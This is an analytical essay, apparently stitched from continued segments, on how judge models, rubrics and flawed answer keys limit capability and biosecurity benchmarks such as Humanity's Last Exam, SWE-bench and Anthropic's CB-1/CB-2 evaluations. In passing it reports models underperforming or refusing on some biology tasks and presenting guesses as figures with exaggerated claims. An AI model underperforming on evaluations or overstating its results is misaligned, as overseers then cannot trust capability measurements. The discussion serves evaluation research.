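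GPT-4o often did not follow false references. On science questions, its accuracy, scored against the reference it was given, fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones drawn at random from other questions. GPT-5 followed the false references almost every time, and its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any dataset. On the science questions, the version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points, while the non-reasoning version lost 49.3. Lee, Hwang and colleagues stress that larger models in the same family did not reliably follow false references more often.

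They treat obedience to the key as a virtue, because a judge that ignores it is not doing its job. On a hazard test, however, a judge that follows instructions better would enforce the expert's mistakes more strictly. If the PCR question named an enzyme that works above the calculated temperature, a judge like GPT-5 would probably still apply criterion 9 as written and deny the point to a model that answered correctly.

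A judge that overrules the reference doesn't help much either. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false reference, and the judges often rejected those answers. But when the key is wrong, a grader must also credit the right answer. The judges objected mainly when the false reference contradicted something they believed. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues used the judge's own mistaken answer as the reference, the drop nearly disappeared. GPT-4o also overruled the false references less often when they were plausible. An expert's mistake on an obscure point of virology would usually be plausible, and few judges would have a firm belief that contradicted it.

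An answer key can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines factual questions with lists of accepted answers. The study's annotators judged 26 answers correct that the dataset had marked wrong. Judges that saw only the list gave these answers average marks between 0.291 and 0.339, while judges that also received facts retrieved from outside gave them between 0.645 and 0.780.

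The grader FactForm accepts any answer that matches the list of accepted answers, unless it contains a serious factual error. If there is no match, FactForm checks the answer against a short note drawn from Wikipedia, and if the note doesn't settle the matter, it relies on the judge model's own knowledge. It retrieves the note using only the question, so the answer cannot influence which evidence is used. In a test on new answers, correct ones received an average mark of 0.918 from FactForm and 0.802 from the best judge that had only the list. Wrong answers received 0.073 and 0.027, respectively. A system that is right 95% of the time would therefore score about 0.88 with FactForm and 0.76 with the other judge.

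Both graders ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the gain came from better information and a different grading procedure rather than from a more capable judge. This is encouraging for tests of established facts. The same approach would help less with a hazardous procedure that nobody has published, because there may be nothing to retrieve. A list of relevant facts also does not show that an untried procedure would work.

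### Closed and open rubrics

A rubric can also let the judge give credit for approaches it doesn't list. An open rubric does this with a clause such as "or any equivalent valid approach", while a closed rubric gives credit only for what it lists.

Small differences in wording decide whether a judge can pass a correct answer that differs from the reference. The judge prompt in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models, requires an answer to be "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". Because of the "and", a correct answer fails if it reaches a different result from the reference. If the prompt said "or" instead, the judge could pass any answer it judged correct, even one that didn't match the reference.

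The clause's position in the PCR rubric also matters. If it follows each of the last four criteria, the new-primer answer still has nothing equivalent to criteria 7 and 9. A single clause covering all four criteria would work better. It would award all four points for any other method that would show whether the primers were at fault, so the new-primer answer could score 1.0.

But the open rubric requires the judge to know some biology. Suppose another answer proposes all six controls and then recommends a more accurate copying enzyme. Such an enzyme makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't help primers attach. Any competent judge will give this answer 0.6 under the closed rubric. Under the open rubric, a judge that knows PCR will still give it 0.6, but one that doesn't may give it 1.0 because the explanation sounds confident.

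In the terms used earlier, opening the rubric raises coverage $c$ and usually also raises $f$, the share of wrong answers that pass. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the judge. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Grading | $c$ | $f$ | Score of a system that is right 95% of the time | Score of a system that is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed rubric | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
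| Open rubric, knowledgeable judge | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Open rubric, credulous judge | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

With $c$ and $f$ fixed, each additional point of true accuracy adds $c - f$ points to the score. This gain is 0.75 for the closed rubric, 0.83 for the knowledgeable judge and 0.60 for the credulous one. Opening the rubric makes the test better at separating systems only if it raises $c$ by more than it raises $f$.

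A developer that mainly wants to avoid missing a dangerous system might accept even the credulous judge. With a cut-off of 0.85, the closed rubric would miss the strong system, and either version of the open rubric would catch it. The weak system stays well below the cut-off in every case. This assumes that the credulous judge recognises more of the good answers. A judge that passes fluent nonsense but rejects unfamiliar methods raises $f$ without raising $c$, which produces false alarms and catches few more dangerous systems.

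A more open standard also gives the judge's other tendencies more influence on the score. This may have affected Jin and colleagues' usability scores, because their judges rate every answer on the same four general scales instead of checking it against a list of required points. Five other judges rescored 360 of the answers, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at only 0.42 to 0.58. GPT-4o-mini rated answers from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points above the average of the other five judges, but answers from other developers' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it. Lin looked for a similar preference under his exam rubrics and did not find one. This contrast is what one would expect if a specific key leaves less room for a judge's preferences, but it is only suggestive because the two studies differ in subject, judges and statistics.

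The case for open rubrics is strongest where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge may be able to follow a proof that it would never have found, and the mathematics question in Lin's experiment kept its spread of scores without an answer key. A laboratory protocol is harder to check by reading, because whether it works can depend on facts about materials that the judge can't work out by reasoning. To grade an unfamiliar protocol fairly, the judge needs much of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

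When the system under test is the most capable model available, the developer has no more capable judge to use. It can use a weaker judge, which may fail to recognise the answers that make the new system dangerous, or have the new system grade itself. A system grading itself has the same knowledge it used to answer, but it will probably also repeat its mistakes. If it treats a flawed method as sound when answering, it will probably do the same when grading. A model from another company might make different mistakes, but the developer would still need evidence that it could grade such answers.

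A cautious developer could grade every answer twice, once with the closed rubric and once with the open clause, and report both scores. If the gap were large, experts could reread the answers that received different grades. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because either the rubric already covers the system's correct answers or the judge cannot recognise the ones the rubric misses.

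## How good are the expert answers that serve as the standard?

An expert can write an answer key that they could not have produced under exam conditions. The person writing a question chooses the topic, takes as long as they need, looks things up and asks colleagues. A test-taker gets questions that other people chose and has much less time. Suppose ten biologists each write a question about an experiment that once took them weeks to fix. Each can answer their own question and two of the other nine. They would average 22% on their colleagues' questions, even though all ten answers in the key are correct.

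A system that beats every one of those biologists may therefore still be far from full marks. The highest ability the test can measure depends on the answer each author worked out for their own question, which can be well above the expert baseline but can also be wrong.

### Virologists and physicians on their own tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has an answer key that is more accurate than the experts who took the test. *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes 322 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed, and other virologists reviewed the questions. Ho and Berg explain that the answers are meant to be impossible to find online, and that many rest on tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and seldom write down. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they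 could use the internet and answered only questions from their own sub-areas.

This score is low partly because experts had to find every correct option. If a question lists five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or 22%.

Wrong keys could also produce a low baseline. The main evidence against this is o3's score of 44% on a slightly different set of the questions. Five statements allow 32 possible answers, so a guesser would match the key about 3% of the time. To match wrong keys much more often than that, a model would have to make the same mistakes as the key's author. This is plausible for errors that are common in the literature, but less so for mistakes about unpublished knowledge. Most of the keys that o3 matched are therefore probably right, but its score is little evidence about the keys it didn't match.

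Physicians also did badly under a standard that physicians wrote. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI collected 5,000 health conversations and had 262 physicians write a separate rubric for each one. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, each worth up to 10 points added or subtracted, and GPT-4.1 is the judge. Replies that physicians wrote without AI scored below those of OpenAI's models from September 2024. Other physicians tried to improve the models' replies, and their versions scored higher than the originals. With replies from April 2025 models, the physicians' versions scored no higher than the originals.

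The unaided physicians' low scores don't show that they gave bad advice. Few physicians write chat replies for a living, and listing twenty things a good answer should mention is easier than writing an answer that includes them all. A short reply can be sound and still lose points for each rubric item it leaves out.

The result for the newer models is harder to interpret. Perhaps the physicians had nothing to add, or perhaps they made real improvements that the rubrics did not list. There were still points to gain, since o3, the best model on the full benchmark, earned only about 60% of them, but the physicians who edited the newer replies did not raise the scores on balance. This suggests that the rubrics still set a higher standard than a physician could reach by editing in the time available. To find out whether the rubrics also left out good edits, other physicians would have to compare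 the original and edited replies without using the rubrics.

"Expert-written" can also imply less expertise than it does in these two cases. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria. One person drafted each question and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. The paper uses "expert" to mean someone with a strong scientific or technical background who is good at designing tasks, but not necessarily a specialist in the topic. Contributors worked only in areas they knew, which is probably enough for consumer research or a business plan. A rubric made this way for a specialised laboratory procedure would stop being an adequate standard much sooner.

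### Wrong answers in the key

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, which leaves little room for dispute over wording or style.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After people checked the problems, Epoch released a revised version in June. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

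The review covered the whole benchmark, so 42% is the error rate for the full set, not counting any errors the reviewers missed. Epoch's figures don't separate wrong answers from badly stated questions. If every error had been a wrong answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original version, but the maximum possible score was probably higher. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the models in broadly the same order.

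Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees. Most questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice. The model o3-mini judges each answer against the official one. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, which also made the original ProtocolQA questions. FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and outside specialists to check the official answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

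*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post, quotes some of the faults. One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The listed answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. If they are right, the listed answer is wrong, and a model that knew the rule would have scored zero on the question. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer is oganesson, an element of which only five atoms have ever been made and which may not be a gas.

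The benchmark's team responded with its own review, which the same post quotes from the revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The review found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. When a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, the figure on the health questions rose to 25%. The team says this way of flagging questions is close to FutureHouse's method.

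The two groups measured different things, and both measures can be wrong. Counting disagreements among experts can miss a wrong answer, because experts who share a misreading will agree with one another. Checking answers against the literature can flag a correct one, because the benchmark accepted questions based on unpublished research. If an author knew something that no paper had yet reported, FutureHouse could have counted a correct answer as contradicted. Even by the lower figure, experts disputed nearly one answer in five.

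*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, audited all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists checked each question and its answer, and the project ran several leading models eight times on each question to see whether they reached the official answer. Internal experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two separate teams proposed repairs for faulty questions, models proposed others, and the internal experts settled on the final versions of 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

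Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the published explanation, which does not affect scores. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
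| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

For each of these models, the gain over all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, so about a quarter of the questions must have had a fault that could affect the score. In biology and medicine, 97% of the faults that Zhai and colleagues found in answers were wrong answers. In chemistry, about 70% were wrong answers, and the rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

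The faults affected some models more than others. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 rose from last of the three models to first, and its overall gap behind Gemini shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. But some of the improvement is built into the repair procedure, because a question was more likely to be sent for repair if models rejected its key, and models also proposed some of the new answers. If several models shared a mistake and the experts accepted it, the mistake would count as a correction and those models' scores would rise.

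### Tests that reject working code

In mathematics and short-answer science, most of these faults were factual errors. Software benchmarks more often have a standard that is correct but too narrow.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a report of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code to resolve it. The project's developers had already fixed the problem and written tests for their fix. The model passes only if its code passes all of these tests, which it can't see. No judge is involved, but the standard still comes from people, who wrote the tests to check one particular fix.

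OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original benchmark. Three software engineers examined each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the best 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later review of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

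In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One problem is to make a diagram tool display type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the developers chose and that does not appear in the problem. A correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests run. This resembles the new-primer answer, except that here anyone can run the code to confirm that it works.

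In another 26 problems, the tests checked for something the model was never asked to do. For example, the developers of one mathematics library had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described only one of them but kept the tests for all three. The last seven problems had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. Across the whole set, the audit shows that at least 82 of 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. That is still a lot, because the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved. If models had failed all 82 faulty problems, the tests would have caused most of the remaining failures.

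But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the problem did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A narrow standard can thus favour a model that has seen the expert's answer over one that works out its own. The same could happen with a laboratory rubric based on a published protocol, where a system that devised an equally good procedure would score lower than one that remembered the protocol.

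OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

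The 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get this second review, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider who says he audited the whole set reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but "unsolvable" is a stricter criterion than "broken".

Some tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so loose that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review in 4.1%. This difference, the largest between the two reviews, may mean that models are better at spotting a standard that rejects good answers than one that accepts bad ones, though a single audit is weak evidence for that.

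Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken ones. Loose tests could account for four to nine of those points, and the rest would come from models that happened to match what a strict test required, or had memorized it. A benchmark with many faults can therefore still produce high scores, which makes the faults easy to overlook.

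### Faults collect where models fail

The way test-makers choose questions can multiply a small error rate. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question for human review only if leading models failed it. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model will appear to fail it unless it makes the same mistake as the question's author. Contributors had an incentive to find questions that models failed, since the best 50 earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

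The benchmark's published figures show how strong this effect could be. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 passed the test of stumping the models. If each attempt was a separate question, 5% had a wrong answer key, and the models' answers never matched a wrong key, then 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or about 27%, would have wrong keys. Human reviewers then had to find these errors, but according to FutureHouse, they did not have to verify a question writer's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

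Similarly, errors in any test's answer key matter more as models improve. On a test of 100 questions with five wrong answers in the key, a system that can answer half of the correctly keyed questions fails about 52, and the errors cause only about a tenth of its failures. A system that can answer 95% of the correctly keyed questions fails about ten, and the errors cause about half of its failures.

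A question that several strong systems answer confidently, in the same way and contrary to the key, is a good candidate for an auditor to review. After the repairs to Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions (the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28, so some of its apparent overconfidence had been justified.

### What the audits imply for hazard tests

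None of these benchmarks is a hazard test, and Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to hazard tests. Developers often hire a small group of specialists to write a hazard test, and these specialists may have no prize to win by defeating a model. That should reduce errors, but far fewer people see their work and could catch the errors that remain.

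Errors in rubrics also affect scores differently from errors in short answer keys. Suppose each criterion in a ten-criterion rubric has a 5% chance of being wrong or too narrow. A perfect answer then loses only 5% of its marks on average, because each fault affects one criterion and not the whole question. This is true even though 40% of the rubrics contain at least one bad criterion, which sounds as alarming as the figure for FrontierMath. The exception is a faulty criterion for a critical failure, which can affect the score for the whole question.

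FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions, answers and explanations were all public. Outsiders can't check a withheld test this way. In Anthropic's May 2025 trial of AI help with acquiring a bioweapon, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the company set a threshold of five times that score, or 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went above 100%. Readers who can't determine the maximum score also can't check the grading criteria for errors.

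The owner of a secret test can still check it for errors. Epoch keeps all but twelve of its FrontierMath problems private, but it published how many it had corrected and how many it had removed. A developer could report the same counts for a hazard test without revealing any questions. It would also help to report how many of the faults were wrong answers and how many were criteria that excluded a valid alternative, since stronger systems are more likely to run into the second kind.

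### Keeping only what experts agree on

The usual remedy for wrong answer keys is to keep only questions on which experts agree. The rules of Humanity's Last Exam required from the start that each answer be unambiguous and accepted by specialists in the field, and they excluded open-ended questions, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Zhai and colleagues went further and set aside anything their experts could not settle. HealthBench has a version with 34 particularly important criteria that physicians validated by consensus.

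Keeping only the questions on which reviewers agree removes errors, but it also removes questions at the edge of knowledge. Suppose test-makers have 100 candidate questions, 80 on settled matters and 20 at the edge of what anyone knows, and the author's answer is always correct. Three reviewers answer independently, and a question stays only if all three agree with the author. Each reviewer agrees 95% of the time on settled questions and 50% of the time on questions at the edge. About 69 of the settled questions remain (80 × 0.95³), but only two or three of the others (20 × 0.5³). The questions at the edge fall from 20% of the test to less than 4%, even though their answers were all correct.

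The questions removed are the ones most useful for recognising a system that knows more than most experts. A reviewer who disagrees with a correct answer is in the same position as a judge whose key lacks the new-primer method. Removing these questions will raise the expert baseline, reduce disputes and make the test a more accurate measure of mastery of accepted knowledge, but it will also lower the highest level of ability the test can measure.

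Consensus doesn't guarantee correctness at the edge of current knowledge either. If most specialists share a mistaken view, reviewers will approve answers that match it and reject correct ones. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions as uncertain, and for some of these the question's author may have been right even though the other experts could not confirm it. They kept these questions and labelled each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so later reviewers can return to them.

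The way reviewers reach agreement strongly affects which questions a test includes. If three reviewers answer separately, they will reject most questions at the edge of expert knowledge. If they instead read the author's reasoning first and can ask for evidence, they may accept answers they would never have found themselves, which is how a test can contain questions that most experts fail. But they may also defer to the author, and a reviewer with only five minutes for a specialised question has little choice but to do so.

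## Does the limit show in the tests behind release decisions?

Anthropic reports biology results for successive models in its system cards, so readers can check whether the scores keep rising as the models improve. The company releases its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to the public and blocks most biology research tasks, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9.

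The company's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

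An earlier wording of CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' published terms. The new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, makes the comparison more concrete, but it compares the model with the people who are hardest to recruit as graders.

Anthropic isn't fully confident that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but treats it as if it does and applies the matching safeguards. Marking down a correct answer on a CB-1 test therefore makes little difference to the release. The same error matters more on a CB-2 test, because Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It holds that judgment "with some uncertainty", and had already found the same decision much less clear for Mythos 5 than for previous models. As a precaution, it gave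 both models tighter biology restrictions than its weaker models, which limits the harm if the decision is wrong.

### Virology scores that stopped rising

Two of the CB-1 tests are long-form virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Anthropic considers an overall score above 0.80 notable.

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
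| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The models improved much more elsewhere over the same period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks, and Mythos 5.1 later led most of the company's internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences. Those benchmarks test other skills, so the long-form scores could be flat because this ability has levelled off. Noise or the grading could also explain the flat scores.

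For the second task, the formula for $S$ implies that a system's score can't exceed $c$, the average mark of its correct answers, as long as correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.94, so its correct answers must have averaged at least that much. A fixed ceiling therefore can't explain why Mythos 5.1 scored only 0.87. The newer model may have done worse, or it may have taken less conventional routes that earned fewer marks. The difference may also be chance, which can't be ruled out because the September card omits the number of attempts behind each score.

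A ceiling is more plausible on the first task, where the scores show only that $c$ is at least 0.81. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports scores from 0.79 to 1.00 for several models on the long-form tasks. An overall score of 1.00 on the first task would rule out a ceiling for that model's answers, but the range covers both tasks, so the 1.00 may come from the other one.

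Refusals also tend to lower scores, so Anthropic ran many of these tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have levelled off as well. Mythos Preview scored 0.57, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, all far above the experts' average of 0.22. The test is multiple choice and needs no judge, so any grading errors would come from the answer key.

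Noise can explain the order of these models. With the old version of Anthropic's software for the test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After a recent update, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which is consistent with the standard error of almost three percentage points for a score of 0.58 on 322 questions. But noise doesn't explain why all the scores are close to 0.58 rather than a higher value such as 0.75.

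A faulty answer key could produce such a cluster. If a model must judge all five statements in a question correctly, a score of 0.58 means it matches the answer key on about 90% of statements. A flawless model would get almost the same score if the key were wrong about one statement in ten, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59. About 41% of the questions would then contain an error. That seems high for a test that other virologists reviewed, but it is close to the share of FrontierMath problems in which Epoch AI had to address errors.

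The models may also have reached the limit of what they can learn from text. Many of the questions rest on tacit knowledge, so a model could stop improving once it has learned what is in print. The overall scores fit this explanation and a faulty answer key equally well.

Results for individual questions would help to show whether the models lacked the knowledge or the answer key was wrong. Models that lacked the knowledge would tend to scatter across the 31 possible wrong answers to a question with five statements, whereas if the key were wrong, they would agree on an answer that differed from it. A shared misconception would produce the same pattern, so virologists could then answer the disputed questions without seeing the key. Mixing in questions that the models got right would keep the virologists from knowing which ones were in dispute.

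For the long-form tasks, the useful figure is the number of marks lost on each criterion. If every model loses the same marks on the first task, experts could read the relevant passages and decide whether the approach would work. If models lose marks on different criteria in different attempts, inconsistent work or inconsistent grading is more likely, and grading the same answer several times would show which. Anthropic could publish these counts without publishing any questions or rubrics.

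### A test that Anthropic plans to drop

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem for one CB-1 test, SecureBio's DNA-synthesis screening test, which scores answers automatically on five criteria. In the September card, Anthropic warns that "some potentially valid approaches may be excluded" and that some solutions that would not work may pass. In the terms used earlier, $c$ is below 1 and $f$ is above 0. Anthropic doesn't estimate how often either error happens.

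The cut-off magnifies the effect of harsh grading. Anthropic defines two levels of concern, and even the lower one requires a model to meet all five criteria for all ten of the test's targets. Mythos 5.1 did so for one target. Every model got the maximum on two of the criteria, so only the other three could separate them. Suppose that grading on each of those three accepts 90% of valid answers and that the errors are independent. A flawless system would then have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing all 30 checks, three for each target, on a single attempt.

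Repeated attempts would raise that chance if the rejections were random, but not if a criterion rejected the same valid approach every time, as one would expect from a scoring rule that excludes that approach.

Anthropic plans to leave the test out of future cards because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether a model's solutions would work. That is sensible because the test errs in both directions, so lowering the cut-off would also let more wrong answers count. The result had little effect on this release, because Anthropic was already applying CB-1 safeguards. It would have mattered more for an earlier model near the threshold, where a score of one in ten could have looked reassuring.

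### Grading a known protocol

In a virology trial reported in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also measured how much a model helps people write a long protocol. Anthropic scored the protocols with a 96-point rubric that also listed 18 critical failures. The control group averaged 27% of the available marks, according to *Section 2*. The highest average was 68%, in a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview". Participants helped by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those helped by Opus 4.6.

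Harsh grading could have affected the points, but it is unlikely to have hidden many workable protocols. If critical failures were spread at random, an average of 4.3 per protocol would leave only about one protocol in 74 without any. For half the protocols to have none, the average would have to be about 0.7, which means about five in six of the recorded critical failures would have to be sound steps graded wrongly. The failures were probably concentrated in some protocols, because a careful participant avoids many errors at once, so a few protocols may have been much better than the average suggests.

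A rubric suits this kind of task better than it suits a novel design. *CB Threat Models*, another outside summary of Anthropic's tests, describes CB-1 as the ability to combine published knowledge and CB-2 as the ability to go beyond it. Someone writing a rubric for a published PCR protocol can look up which enzymes other laboratories have substituted, which temperatures they used and what went wrong when they skipped a step. The rubric can then list these variations and, with good evidence, treat certain errors as critical failures.

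Suppose a model proposes a way of copying DNA that nobody has tried. The rubric's author has no record of successful variations, so they can't be sure which departures from normal practice would make the method fail. Requiring a temperature cycle, for example, would be reasonable for PCR but wrong for a method that works at one temperature. Adding more criteria like this would make the rubric more detailed but no better at testing the new method.

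### Experts' ratings at the higher threshold

For CB-2, Anthropic therefore relies heavily on the opinions of people who have worked with the model. It also runs automated sequence-design tests, which don't depend on a rubric in the same way. The company argues for using several kinds of evidence because automated tests are short, bounded tasks chosen to draw out particular skills. They may miss a general improvement that speeds up all biological research, and they may not reflect how people use a model in a real laboratory. Anthropic calls automated tests necessary but not sufficient.

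Its experts try to develop dangerous scenarios with the model's help, then rate how much it helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. In shortened form, the scale is:

| Rating | Help from the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | A basic summary of published work, like that of a junior specialist |
| 2 | Specific information that saves an expert meaningful time |
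| 3 | Guidance comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare, crucial insights comparable to those of a "world-leading expert" |

The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. No expert in Anthropic's tests has given any model a 4. The experts also rated each scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3 and judged most scenarios largely feasible.

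These ratings avoid one weakness of a rubric. An expert who reads the new-primer answer can see that the approach would reveal the fault, even if they would have searched for a better temperature themselves. They can also ask the model for its reasons and look up its claims.

A rating of 4 is harder to give reliably. It is for information that few experts could provide, so most raters would have to recognise an insight they could not have supplied. This is sometimes easy, because a good idea can look obvious once explained, but an unfamiliar proposal can look like a mistake until someone tries it. A rater who is unsure may reasonably settle for a 2 or 3, and the model's best idea would then go unrecorded.

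Experts can also be too generous. Red teamers found numbers that were off by as much as a factor of ten, guesses presented as figures, and exaggerated claims about what a design could do. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. A virologist rating advice about formulation might miss a mistake that a formulation specialist would notice, which would make the model look more capable than it is. An average of experts' ratings can therefore contain errors in both directions.

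A rater doesn't need to know the best possible design to notice some of the weaknesses that led Anthropic to rule out CB-2. The model tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It dismissed practical obstacles until someone objected, then readily changed its plan. It also proposed work that ignored stated limits on staff and laboratory space. Because a rater can notice these weaknesses without that knowledge, they are stronger evidence than a low mark for originality alone.

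The experts used the version of Mythos 5.1 that was not trained to refuse, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

### When graders can't tell specialists from generalists

Anthropic has also tested the comparison at the centre of CB-2, between people who have a model's help and people with rare expertise. Frontier Design Group ran the exercise, in which five teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team had 16 hours and consisted of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models. The biologist was a plant-disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. Independent experts graded the plans.

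The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest mark for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

Frontier Design Group and Anthropic conclude that the model largely closed the gap in this scenario, but that specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical details, including a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. If they are right, the exercise counts against Anthropic's confidence that the model falls short of CB-2, although plant-disease specialists are not necessarily world-leading experts and the task involved protecting a crop rather than weapons work.

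The graders may also have struggled because they couldn't distinguish excellent plans from merely competent ones, whoever wrote them. A few important technical details are easy to miss in a long document, and a plan that combines familiar ideas fluently can look as good as one with a better strategy. Anthropic doesn't report on any team that worked without the model, so the result can't show whether the generalists improved or the graders failed to see differences between the plans.

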